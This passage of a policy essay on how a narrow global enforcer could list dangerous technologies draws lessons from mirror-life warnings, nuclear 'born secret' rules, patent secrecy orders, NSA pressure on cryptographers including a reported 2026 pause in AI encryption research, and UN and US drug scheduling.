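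The wording of a ban matters wherever its limits are set. Alta Charo, a legal scholar, told the workshop that some early bans on human cloning had also covered laboratory work that nobody meant to stop, because legislators defined cloning badly. In the 1970s, bans on fetal tissue research often covered embryos for the same reason. She also criticized a 2015 call to pause heritable gene editing until there was a "societal consensus". Nobody defined the consensus, so nobody could show that it had been reached, and the pause was in effect a prohibition. The "compelling evidence" that would lift the ban on mirror life has the same weakness.

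GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation, similarly preferred clear, narrow red lines to sweeping frameworks meant to anticipate every danger. But the subject had already begun to widen at the end of 2025, when the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that other kinds of biological research might inadvertently open the way to mirror life. The warning was probably correct, but warnings like it could turn a list of one organism into a list of techniques.

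Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the experts she consults feel it is too early to draw any lines, and she asks what signs would show that it no longer was. Without an answer, officials could keep saying it is too early until the technology has become hard to control, the problem Collingridge's dilemma describes.

### Mapping technologies in advance

An enforcer could avoid much of the dilemma if it knew years ahead where the dangers were. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that such knowledge has a logical limit. If human knowledge grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. Since discoveries change history, he concluded, nobody can scientifically predict its course either. Popper accepted that people can predict what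 would happen under stated conditions, as an engineer does when she calculates what weight would break a bridge.

People drawing from Bostrom's urn are similarly ignorant, since they do not see a ball's colour until they have drawn it. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), replies that they should "look into the urn, identify black balls", presumably so that they can avoid drawing them. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that shows what each invention requires and leads to. Researchers would then mark the dangerous branches. He hopes this would reduce the need for global surveillance, which he fears could radicalize more people into wanting to destroy civilization.

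He thinks the map is possible because engineers develop technologies in steps, each building on something nearby. Good mechanics can find a fault in a car without knowing every one of its tens of thousands of parts, because they know roughly how the parts fit together. Researchers can also study machines that nobody can build yet by asking what known physics allows.

One weakness of the analogy is that mechanics learn from cars other people have already built and broken, but nobody has watched another civilization develop its technologies.

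Ćirković answers the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map by pointing out that experts have often been wrong to call things impossible. Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann thought in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković admits that such errors do not prove the map feasible, but he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. His examples seem to help the sceptic more, because a mapmaker would have consulted people like Wright and von Neumann, who knew as much about their subjects as anybody alive.

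Mirror bacteria are a success for Ćirković. If the warning is right, scientists identified a black ball at least a decade before anyone could draw it. This doesn't refute Popper, because imagining a mirror cell required no future knowledge. A mirror cell is the mirror image of an existing cell, so biologists could work out much of its behaviour from what they already knew. Their forecast was conditional, like the engineer's. The physicist Leo Szilard had less knowledge to work from when he conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, partly inspired by an H. G. Wells novel. He could roughly foresee the danger, but not which element would produce it, since nobody discovered the fission of uranium until 1938.

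People can foresee a technology accurately and still misjudge its danger. Louis Pasteur had imagined reversed life in the nineteenth century, and the 1992 warning pointed to its likely resistance to attack, yet governments were still funding work towards it in 2019. Collingridge assumed that regulators miss the early period because they lack knowledge, but here the main problem seems to have been inattention. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in the biosecurity group at the funder Open Philanthropy suggested looking into the risks. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. The eventual working group combined chemists with immunologists and ecologists, the kind of specialists who were consulted too little on the 1976 rules for recombinant DNA.

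An enforcer should be careful about generalizing from this case. People notice conspicuous dangers early, and mirror life is unusually easy to describe before it exists. It is also unusually easy to give up, because no industry sells mirror bacteria, no patients are waiting for them, and several of the people most able to make them signed the warning. Most of the danger lies in a single end product, which would not be true of a general-purpose tool. If ten technologies are this dangerous and only two are this conspicuous, finding one of the two early is almost no evidence that we would find the other eight early.

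Nobody has confirmed that mirror bacteria are a black ball. Tests on mirror molecules could show that immune systems cope better than the signatories feared, but no safe test can confirm that a mirror bacterium would kill anyone.

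## Secret and published lists in nuclear weapons, patents and cryptography

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria had to describe them, so anyone who wants to kill billions of people can now read a long report on an organism that might do it. Publishing was probably still right, because nobody can make the bacteria yet and researchers needed to know what to avoid. A narrow global enforcer would face the same choice for every entry on its list. Publishing the whole list would give readers a guide to the most promising ways of causing a catastrophe, but if the list were secret, law-abiding scientists could not follow it and outsiders could not point out its mistakes.

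CoCom's secret export lists worked only because members such as Britain and the United States published national versions for companies to read.

### How a list can be an information hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom used the term for risks that arise from spreading true information. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known, because a malicious person may not know which of many ideas is worth pursuing until he sees a warning about it.

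Control lists contain few recipes, so the main risk of publishing one is that it draws attention to the technologies on it. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that his group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer in Kabul two years later.

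Secrecy can attract attention too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

Keeping an enforcer narrow is difficult because the specific entries that restrict the least research are also the most dangerous to publish. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, a ban precise enough to leave physics departments alone would have to mention the metal object, the glass and the current, which would give away the recipe. A ban on "unusual electrical experiments" would reveal little but stop a great deal of physics.

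The danger also depends on who could use the hint. Listing plutonium plants helps almost nobody, because any state able to build one already employs people who know what it is for. Listing something that a graduate student could do in a month is much riskier.

### Nuclear data that is secret from birth

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all nuclear information secret instead of listing particular secrets. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission judged safe to publish. People call such data "born secret" because no official has to examine it before it becomes restricted. Under the law's wording, a physicist who worked out a bomb design on her own would have restricted data as soon as she thought of it. She could go to prison for publishing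 it if she had reason to believe that it would give another country an advantage.

This is default-deny applied to knowledge, so officials list only the exceptions. The army had already taken this approach in August 1945, when it released the Smyth Report, a history of the bomb project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's powers, has published a list of declassification decisions going back to 1946. Scientists can use it to check what they may discuss, and spies who read it learn nothing directly about what remains secret.

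An outsider may learn something from what censors remove. The first printing of the Smyth Report included a remark about a problem in running reactors, and censors removed the remark from a later edition. Soviet translators compared the two editions and noticed the omission, which suggested that the problem was important.

The range of secret nuclear information has shrunk since 1946, especially for nuclear power. Congress let private companies into the industry in 1954, and the Commission declassified much of what they needed. The law allows data to be declassified if it can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Members of the public can propose a subject for declassification, but the department decides. Restricted data does not become public automatically, unlike many other American government secrets, which do so after 25 years unless officials claim an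 exemption.

The rule can still apply to private research. In 2001 the department classified parts of SILEX, an Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers. Bostrom told researchers to avoid this type of work, so a narrow enforcer would probably have listed it too.

Born secrecy is tolerable in nuclear weapons research because physicists can usually tell when their work involves bombs or fissionable material. If an enforcer declared that all knowledge useful for causing a catastrophe was born secret, a biologist would have no similar way to tell whether her work was covered. She would have to ask about nearly everything or risk breaking the law by accident.

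### United States v. Progressive

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, was about to print an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had never had access to classified documents. He relied on published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and he wanted to show that nuclear secrecy mostly kept citizens out of the debate. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of material from the article. The government replied that the material contained restricted data and sued to stop publication.

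Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction in March. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The same reasoning can justify banning pathogen research on slight suspicion, but Warren gave no probability of catastrophe. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, and thought only that it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster.

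The lawsuit then helped spread the information the government wanted to protect. Morland's article had been one amateur's theory, but by suing, officials indicated that he was largely right, and their sworn statements hinted at which parts mattered. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained about this in a letter to Senator John Glenn. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and a student newspaper in California printed it.

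An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, because someone had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison published the letter on 16 September, and the next day the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, which ran Morland's article in its November issue.

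The magazine never got a proper chance to contest the classification. Its lawyers obtained security clearances, but its editors refused them because clearance would have limited what they could publish. The editors therefore could not see some of the evidence against them, and their lawyers were not allowed to describe it. The government dropped the case before an appeal court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when applied to a private person's ideas.

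Any enforcer that allowed appeals would have some of this trouble, because everyone could infer from a contested hearing that officials think the subject matters. The enforcer could contest a few harmless papers as decoys, though their authors would reasonably object. American officials now mostly refuse to comment on whether published claims about weapons are right, which reveals less, but this works only when they don't try to suppress the claims. To keep Morland's subject secret in 1979, the government would have had to censor two newspapers, private letters to senators and a public library.

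### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 restricts inventions one at a time. The US patent office receives roughly 600,000 applications a year and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency considers publication harmful to national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys can lose her rights to the invention and go to prison for up to two years. Applications not under an order proceed normally.

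The number of orders in force rose from about 5,000 in 2007 to roughly 6,000 in the early 2020s, according to figures the Federation of American Scientists obtained through records requests. Each year the office typically imposes around a hundred orders, or about one for every 6,000 applications, and lifts a few dozen.

The yearly rate is too low to look like control over invention in general. But in peacetime each order expires after a year unless an agency asks to renew it, so a stock of 6,000 means that agencies keep renewing old ones. Renewing an order takes less effort than working out whether a decades-old invention is still sensitive, and nobody will blame an official for renewing it. An enforcer that relied on expiry dates to keep its list short could easily have the same problem. Requiring a fresh written case for each renewal, or approval from someone who did not sign the original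 order, would help.

Screeners work from a list of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies draw up. The 1971 edition, which the Federation published decades later, included solar cells that convert more than 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity. That efficiency was remarkable then but is common in rooftop panels now. Because the list was secret, a company with a harmless improvement to its panels could not know that it was near a threshold, so it had no reason to tell the government that the threshold was out of date.

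An inventor can ask the agency to lift the order or let her show the invention to particular people, and she can appeal to the secretary of commerce. She can also claim compensation for the damage the order causes, and sue if the offer is too low. Such claims are hard to win because she has to prove what she would have earned from a product she could not sell, often without being free to discuss it with potential customers.

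Compensating researchers whose work becomes illegal is still a good idea, and MIRI's draft treaty has no provision like this. If the enforcer had to pay for its mistakes out of its own budget, its accounts would at least include the benefits lost from research it stopped.

### The National Security Agency and academic cryptographers

The patent law applies only to people who seek patents. This left a gap in the 1970s, when academics began to publish serious work on cryptography, the mathematics of codes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, had dominated the subject in the United States for decades. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

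In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that its cryptography publications and conferences might break arms-export law. The agency said he had acted on his own. The letter worried Stanford's lawyers. Because the university could more easily defend a professor than a student, Hellman presented papers on behalf of two of his students that October, and nobody prosecuted him.

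The following year the patent office imposed secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions, one by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and the other by a group in Seattle. The inventors had developed their devices without government money. They protested publicly, and officials lifted both orders within months. In 1980 the NSA offered to fund part of the work of Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, in place of his usual civilian funder. Adleman objected because he feared the agency would control what he could publish.

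The agency's director, Bobby Inman, decided to negotiate. A study group under the American Council on Education, which included academics and the NSA's lawyer, recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. If the agency wanted changes and an author disagreed, five reviewers with security clearances would advise on the dispute. The NSA would choose two, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names suggested by the National Academy of Sciences. Davida dissented, arguing that researchers should accept no restraints.

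The agency asked for changes to only a small share of the papers it received, and the system depended on authors' cooperation because they could ignore its advice. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented. The NSA objected to publication and Xerox held the paper back, but a reader leaked a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

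Restraint also did little to keep the ideas secret. In 1997 Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, revealed that its mathematicians had discovered public-key cryptography by the early 1970s. GCHQ had kept the discovery secret, but the academics found the same idea within a few years. Their work became the basis of secure online shopping and banking. It surely made eavesdropping harder for the NSA, but that falls far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

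### The pause of 2026

The NSA is now worried about AI companies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in talks that began in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause.

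Sources in a Reuters report say that all three companies paused at the agency's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026), but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did. On 8 December, Barrett reported that the agency was disputing accounts of the request (*NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

The agency has also shared proposed rules with the companies, according to Geo News. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would find it harder to search for weaknesses, and the NSA would get a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) adds that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption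 research, and that the agency's legal authority is unclear.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and consulted officials on what to disclose and when, but they did not mention a pause.

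This partial secrecy caused obvious problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) describes outsiders studying the NSA's guidance for clues about what the companies had found, much as Soviet translators once studied the Smyth Report. As he understands it, experts who have been briefed must keep quiet or risk losing access to the most important news in their field.

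But the government could guide law-abiding people without explaining the flaws. It told them to move to newer encryption standards, which the companies say do not share those flaws. A system administrator can follow that instruction without knowing why the old method is unsafe. Publishing the safe alternative instead of the danger seems the best feature of the episode, though it works only when an alternative exists.

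Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems people already use, but she distinguishes this from "slowing down scientific discovery itself" (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that a code earns trust by surviving serious attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She acknowledges that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers with nothing to sell would make the same argument. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) makes a similar case for open research with responsible disclosure.

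One of Reuters' sources estimated that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If both numbers are right, the pause has used up almost two-thirds of the lead. The best argument for the pause is that China might steal the results if the research went ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also said the government was right to make these decisions.

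A global enforcer could pause the work in China too, which would largely answer Goldwasser's point about borders. Her point about trust would still apply. If the enforcer stopped everyone from attacking codes, people would keep relying on bad ones, and the first to discover the flaws might be someone who had ignored the ban.

Secrecy also causes odd results when the researchers are foreign. According to Geo News, some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the US government classifies it. Something similar happened in 1987, when the US patent office imposed a secrecy order on three Israeli researchers, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir. Their work built on zero-knowledge proofs, a technique Goldwasser co-invented for proving a statement without revealing why it is true. They had already lectured on their method in several countries, and the government soon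 withdrew the order.

The restrictions may reach beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, in what he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He thinks the government's approach to encryption is smart and proactive, and he may be right. But outsiders do not know which models officials stopped or why, so they cannot tell whether the wider reviews have stayed narrow.

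### Lists that are partly secret

An enforcer does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Design | What outsiders learn | Who can check the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Public categories with secret parameters | Which subjects are sensitive | Officials who know the parameters |
| Confidential advance rulings | Nothing, unless applicants talk | Each applicant, for her own project |
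| Cleared outside reviewers | Only what the reviewers may publish | The reviewers |
| Automatic publication after a set time | Everything, but late | Anyone, afterwards |

Export control regimes already use the first design to some extent, since officials have confidential handbooks to help them apply the public lists. For research, a rule might require permission to make certain viruses more contagious beyond some level, without stating the level. This reveals less than a full entry would, but careful scientists who do not know the limit will stay well below it and so avoid some permitted work, which officials may never notice.

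Advance rulings would fix this by letting a researcher ask the enforcer privately whether her project crosses the secret limit. But a malicious applicant could ask too. If the limit is a whole number between 1 and 1,000, he could find it with ten yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. The enforcer would have to verify who was asking, answer only about real projects and watch for people who submit a series of similar ones. These checks would be easy enough for a university to satisfy but annoying for an independent researcher.

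Computers can sometimes apply a secret list without showing it to anyone. SecureDNA, a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, uses cryptography to compare a customer's order with a database of hazardous sequences without revealing either to the other side. This works because a DNA sequence is a string of letters that a machine can match, whereas someone would still have to read and judge a research proposal.

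Cleared reviewers could do that, and the 1981 plan is a reasonable model because the NSA would not have appointed most of its reviewers. They would need the power to remove entries as well as to advise. They should also be free to publish totals, such as 40 of 300 listings overturned, to give the public some idea of whether the enforcer was overclassifying without identifying any listing. But the reviewers would depend on the enforcer for their clearances, and a government that disliked their findings could replace them.

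Automatic publication suits dangers that fade with time. Google's security researchers normally give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new encryption standards in the first half of 2027, and they could explain the weaknesses once most other organizations had also moved. But the genetic sequence of a lethal virus may be just as dangerous in 25 years, so an enforcer would need exceptions, and officials would be tempted to use them too freely. They would have no good reason to withhold the file on a project they had listed by mistake and later found harmless.

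## Drug scheduling and the separation of listing from enforcement

Reviewers who need the enforcer's permission to see its files cannot be very independent of it. A stronger safeguard would be to have a separate body decide what is dangerous, leaving the enforcer only to stop people from making or using it. The UN Security Council, by contrast, both judges threats to peace and orders action against them.

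Narcotics control is the fullest existing example of separating listing from enforcement. It covers nearly every country, and people who break its rules can spend decades in prison. No drug is likely to kill 15 per cent of humanity, but the officials who write the drug schedules have had to classify hundreds of new substances, often before anyone knew much about them.

### How a synthetic cannabinoid reached the UN's list

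The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs consolidated half a century of earlier treaties, as the legal scholar Neil Boister recounts in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*. It covers opium, coca, cannabis and similar drugs, while the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers most others, including LSD and amphetamines. Any member state or the World Health Organization (WHO) can propose a change to the schedules. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence assesses the substance and recommends a decision, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of 53 governments, votes on the recommendation. A separate International Narcotics Control Board monitors whether countries comply, and national police and customs officers enforce the controls.

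MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic chemical that acts on the same receptors as cannabis, recently went through these steps. The expert committee reviewed it in Geneva in October 2025 and recommended control. In February the FDA published the recommendation in a notice, *International Drug Scheduling* (2026), as it does before the United States decides how to vote. The Commission listed the drug in March along with two synthetic opioids, and countries must now control all three, according to WHO (2026). A listing under the 1971 convention takes full effect 180 days after the UN notifies governments, so the process took about a year. During those 180 days any member state could have asked the UN's Economic and Social Council to overturn the decision.

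The 1961 convention requires a simple majority of the governments that vote, and the Commission can accept or reject WHO's recommendation but not substitute its own. The 1971 convention requires two-thirds of all 53 members, or 36 votes, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. WHO's assessment settles the medical and scientific questions, but governments may also consider economic, social and legal factors.

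The experts sometimes stop a listing. China proposed in 2014 that the Commission list ketamine, which people take as a party drug. WHO's committee advised against it because surgeons in poor countries rely on ketamine as an anaesthetic. The Commission postponed its vote in 2015 and did not list the drug. American regulators approved a closely related drug for severe depression in 2019. An enforcement agency that saw ketamine mainly in police seizures would probably have listed it.

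### The American health department's veto

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 divides the work in a similar way. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) places drugs in five schedules. Schedule I is the strictest and permits no use outside approved research. Before the DEA can list a drug permanently through the ordinary procedure, it must ask the health department for a scientific evaluation. If the department recommends against controlling the drug, the DEA cannot control it.

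The statute also makes the health department's other recommendations "binding", but officials disagree about what that means. In *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (2025), the legal scholar Mason Marks writes that the department believes its recommendations bind the DEA throughout the scheduling process, while the DEA believes they bind it only until it publishes a proposed rule. The Justice Department's lawyers sided with the DEA in 2024. Marks thinks Congress meant to leave science to the health department, but that the department has largely given up this power by adopting the DEA's findings and proposals as its own.

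The criteria give both agencies wide discretion. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026), a 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the FDA had never defined "potential for abuse", the main test for listing a drug. Kreit's *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* (2026) notes that the statute does not define "currently accepted medical use" either, and that the DEA has long read the phrase strictly.

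The GAO also found that the DEA's decision agreed with the health department's recommendation in all 84 completed cases, as Hasse (2026) reports in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*. This agreement doesn't show whether the separation works. The two would always agree if the health department approved whatever the DEA wanted, but also if the DEA dropped any proposal it expected the department to refuse. The best evidence for the veto is therefore a case that never reached a final decision. In 2016 the DEA announced an emergency ban on the main active chemicals in kratom, a plant that many Americans use for pain, and withdrew it after a public outcry. The health department first recommended a permanent listing, then withdrew its recommendation in 2018, saying the evidence was too weak. The DEA has not listed kratom itself since, though in 2026 it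 moved against a concentrated component by the emergency route, as the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* describes.

### Fentanyl and the emergency order that became permanent

Emergency scheduling mostly avoids the separation between listing and enforcement. If the DEA finds an "imminent hazard to the public safety", it can put a drug in Schedule I after thirty days' notice. The agency must consider the health department's comments but does not need the department's recommendation, and courts cannot directly review the order. The order lasts two years, or three if proceedings to schedule the drug permanently are under way.

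In February 2018 the DEA used this power against fentanyl-related substances. Fentanyl is a very strong opioid, and illegal drug makers had been altering its molecule slightly to make versions that were not on any schedule. The DEA had been listing these one by one, always after people had started dying from them. It now banned every chemical that differed from fentanyl in certain ways, including chemicals nobody had ever made.

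FDA officials told the GAO that the class could contain nearly 24 million substances, depending on which changes to the molecule are included (Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026)). The ordinary procedure for permanent listing requires the health department to evaluate each one. At a hundred evaluations a day, this would take more than 650 years. The DEA did not ask the department to begin until April 2019, and the first evaluations came back in July 2020.

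Congress repeatedly extended the two-year temporary order banning fentanyl-related substances, eventually until 30 September 2025, and made the ban permanent in July of that year with the HALT Fentanyl Act. By then the order had lasted more than seven years, and lifting it would have looked like legalizing fentanyl. Congress could make the ban permanent without any scientific finding because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025) explains, it may list a drug whether or not the drug meets the statutory criteria.

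The ban had good reasons behind it. Illegal chemists could invent new fentanyl variants much faster than officials could study them, and police found far fewer new variants after 2018, though China's 2019 ban on the whole class probably accounts for part of the decline. Some producers moved to nitazenes, a family of opioids with a different structure that includes the two opioids the UN listed in March 2026.

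But a class defined by chemical structure includes harmless substances. Federal scientists who tested a few dozen of the substances found several with little or no opioid activity and one that seemed to work like naloxone, the antidote for opioid overdoses. In 2021, the Biden administration proposed giving the health department a quick procedure for removing such chemicals from the class. The 2025 statute has no such procedure, so the chemicals most likely to yield a better antidote are in the same schedule as heroin.

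### Additions and removals

WHO officials said the expert committee has reviewed about 450 substances since 1949 (CND Blog, *The forty-eighth Expert Committee on Drug Dependence*, 2025). The 1971 convention started with about thirty substances and now covers more than 160. Substances are very rarely removed, though the Commission dropped propylhexedrine, a decongestant, in 1991, a few years after listing it. New drugs arrive steadily, and the committee had five more to review at its next meeting (UNODC, *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review*, 2026).

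The Congressional Research Service identified nine laws since 1970 in which the US Congress changed the drug schedules itself or ordered the attorney general to do so. Several made only minor changes. Only one removed anything from the schedules, by exempting hemp in 2018, and Congress narrowed that exemption in November 2025. The DEA has removed perhaps a dozen drugs through its own procedure. Most were medicines such as naloxone that were controlled because they are chemically related to opium, and that are not used recreationally. The recent removals usually began with a petition from a company with a product to sell, much as manufacturers push for deletions from export control lists.

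The separation has therefore kept some drugs off the lists but has done little to shorten them. This is roughly what one should expect when two bodies must agree to any change, because the veto makes entries harder to add and equally hard to remove. Emergency orders and acts of Congress have made adding them easier again.

### Cannabis and coca

Governments put cannabis under the strictest controls in 1961, and WHO's committee did not formally review that decision until 2018. It then recommended several changes. Governments twice postponed the vote, and on 2 December 2020 the Commission adopted one of the recommendations, removing cannabis from Schedule IV, the 1961 convention's list of especially dangerous drugs with little medical value. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so most controls remained. The change passed by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention, and would have fallen nine votes short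 under the 1971 convention's rule.

Those who wanted coca leaf removed from Schedule I fared worse. People in the Andes have chewed coca or brewed it as tea for thousands of years. According to *Coca Chronicles*, published by WOLA, a human rights group that favours reform, the 1961 listing rested on biased WHO rulings from the 1950s. Bolivia asked for a review, with Colombia's support. The review found that prohibiting coca did more harm than the plant itself, according to Marijuana Moment's *Coca prohibition is more harmful than the plant itself*. One campaigner thought the committee could hardly recommend keeping it in Schedule I.

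In December 2025 the committee recommended keeping coca leaf listed. It relied partly on the convention's "convertibility" criterion, which covers any substance that can be turned into a listed drug, because cocaine can be extracted from the leaf. It also argued that removing the leaf would weaken controls on cocaine, according to TNI's *Coca review denouement*. Jelsma and Walsh, in *Coca Chronicles*, call this use of the criterion controversial because the committee had found no evidence that the leaf seriously harms public health.

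The committee's argument is better than its critics allow, and the 1946 atomic plan listed uranium mines for much the same reason. But the episode shows how a separate expert body can block a removal. The Commission can remove a drug from the 1961 schedules only on WHO's recommendation, so once the committee had said no, governments that disagreed could not vote to remove the drug.

Bolivia found another way out by leaving the convention at the start of 2012 and rejoining a year later with a reservation that allows coca chewing on its territory. The reservation would stand unless a third of the member states objected, and only 15 did. Bolivia therefore got in a year what it has been denied under the scheduling procedure. Under a singleton, nobody could leave and rejoin on better terms.

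American cannabis policy has changed more, but mostly outside the ordinary procedure. In 1972 campaigners petitioned the government to move marijuana out of Schedule I. The DEA's administrative judge recommended doing so in 1988, but the agency's head overruled him, and the litigation ended in 1994 with marijuana still in Schedule I. President Biden asked for a new review in 2022. The health department recommended Schedule III the next year, and the Justice Department proposed the change in May 2024, but the hearing then stalled, as Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026) recounts.

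In April 2026 the acting attorney general moved FDA-approved and state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III immediately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026), he used a power to schedule drugs as the treaties require that lets him skip the usual findings and procedures. He said he had chosen the schedule closest to the health department's findings, though he did not have to. By mid-November the DEA had registered more than 900 medical dispensaries (FDA Law Blog's *Controlled Substances*).

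A wider hearing on all marijuana was due to begin in June. The DEA's judge suspended the case in September after opponents asked him to consider the GAO's report on scheduling procedures. He later refused to hear more testimony but accepted new briefs, as Angell (2026) reports in *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*. The parties had filed their final briefs by 6 November, but the judge had not yet decided, according to *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026).

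### Who controls the evidence

A veto is of little use to experts who cannot get evidence. From 1968 until 2021, the University of Mississippi grew all the cannabis that American scientists could legally study, because the government licensed no other grower. Researchers complained that it was weak and unlike anything patients used. In 2016, the DEA refused a petition to reschedule marijuana, partly because adequate clinical studies were lacking. Similarly, Marijuana Moment notes that researchers interested in coca often cannot obtain the leaves.

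The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces the drug schedules, also runs the hearings on what they list. Scientists contested the listing of two psychedelics, DOI and DOC, the first of which is a standard tool for studying serotonin receptors in the brain. A DEA judge heard the case but could only make a recommendation to the head of the agency. According to the judge's decision, *Scheduling of DOI and DOC* (2025), the government called two witnesses, and one was a DEA official whose section drafts regulations.

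Schedule I makes research harder. An American scientist studying a Schedule I drug needs a special registration, approval of her protocol, and secure storage, requirements that scientists studying Schedule III drugs mostly avoid. It is less clear how much research this prevents. David Nutt, Leslie King and David Nichols argued in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2013 that such rules had held back treatments for depression and addiction for decades. Psychiatrists had published more than a thousand papers on LSD and related drugs before governments banned the drugs, and then almost stopped. The decline also had other causes. Congress had imposed stricter rules for drug trials in 1962, and the company that made LSD stopped supplying it in 1965, five years before the Controlled Substances Act.

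Congress acknowledged the problem when it made the fentanyl ban permanent, and let scientists run studies at several sites under a single registration. This helps laboratories that already work with such drugs, but it does much less for a chemist who has not started and can choose another molecule that requires no registration. In interviews for GAO's 2021 report *Synthetic Opioids*, research organizations raised a different worry, that courts would convict people over substances that later turned out to have little or no potential for abuse.

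### The case against separation

| Route | Who may propose a change | What the experts can do | Whose silence blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 convention | Any member state or WHO | Limit governments to yes or no | WHO's |
| 1971 convention | Any member state or WHO | Settle the medical and scientific questions | WHO's, and that of absent or abstaining governments |
| Ordinary American procedure | The DEA, the health department or any interested person | Veto a listing | The health department's |
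| American emergency order | The DEA | Comment | Nobody's |

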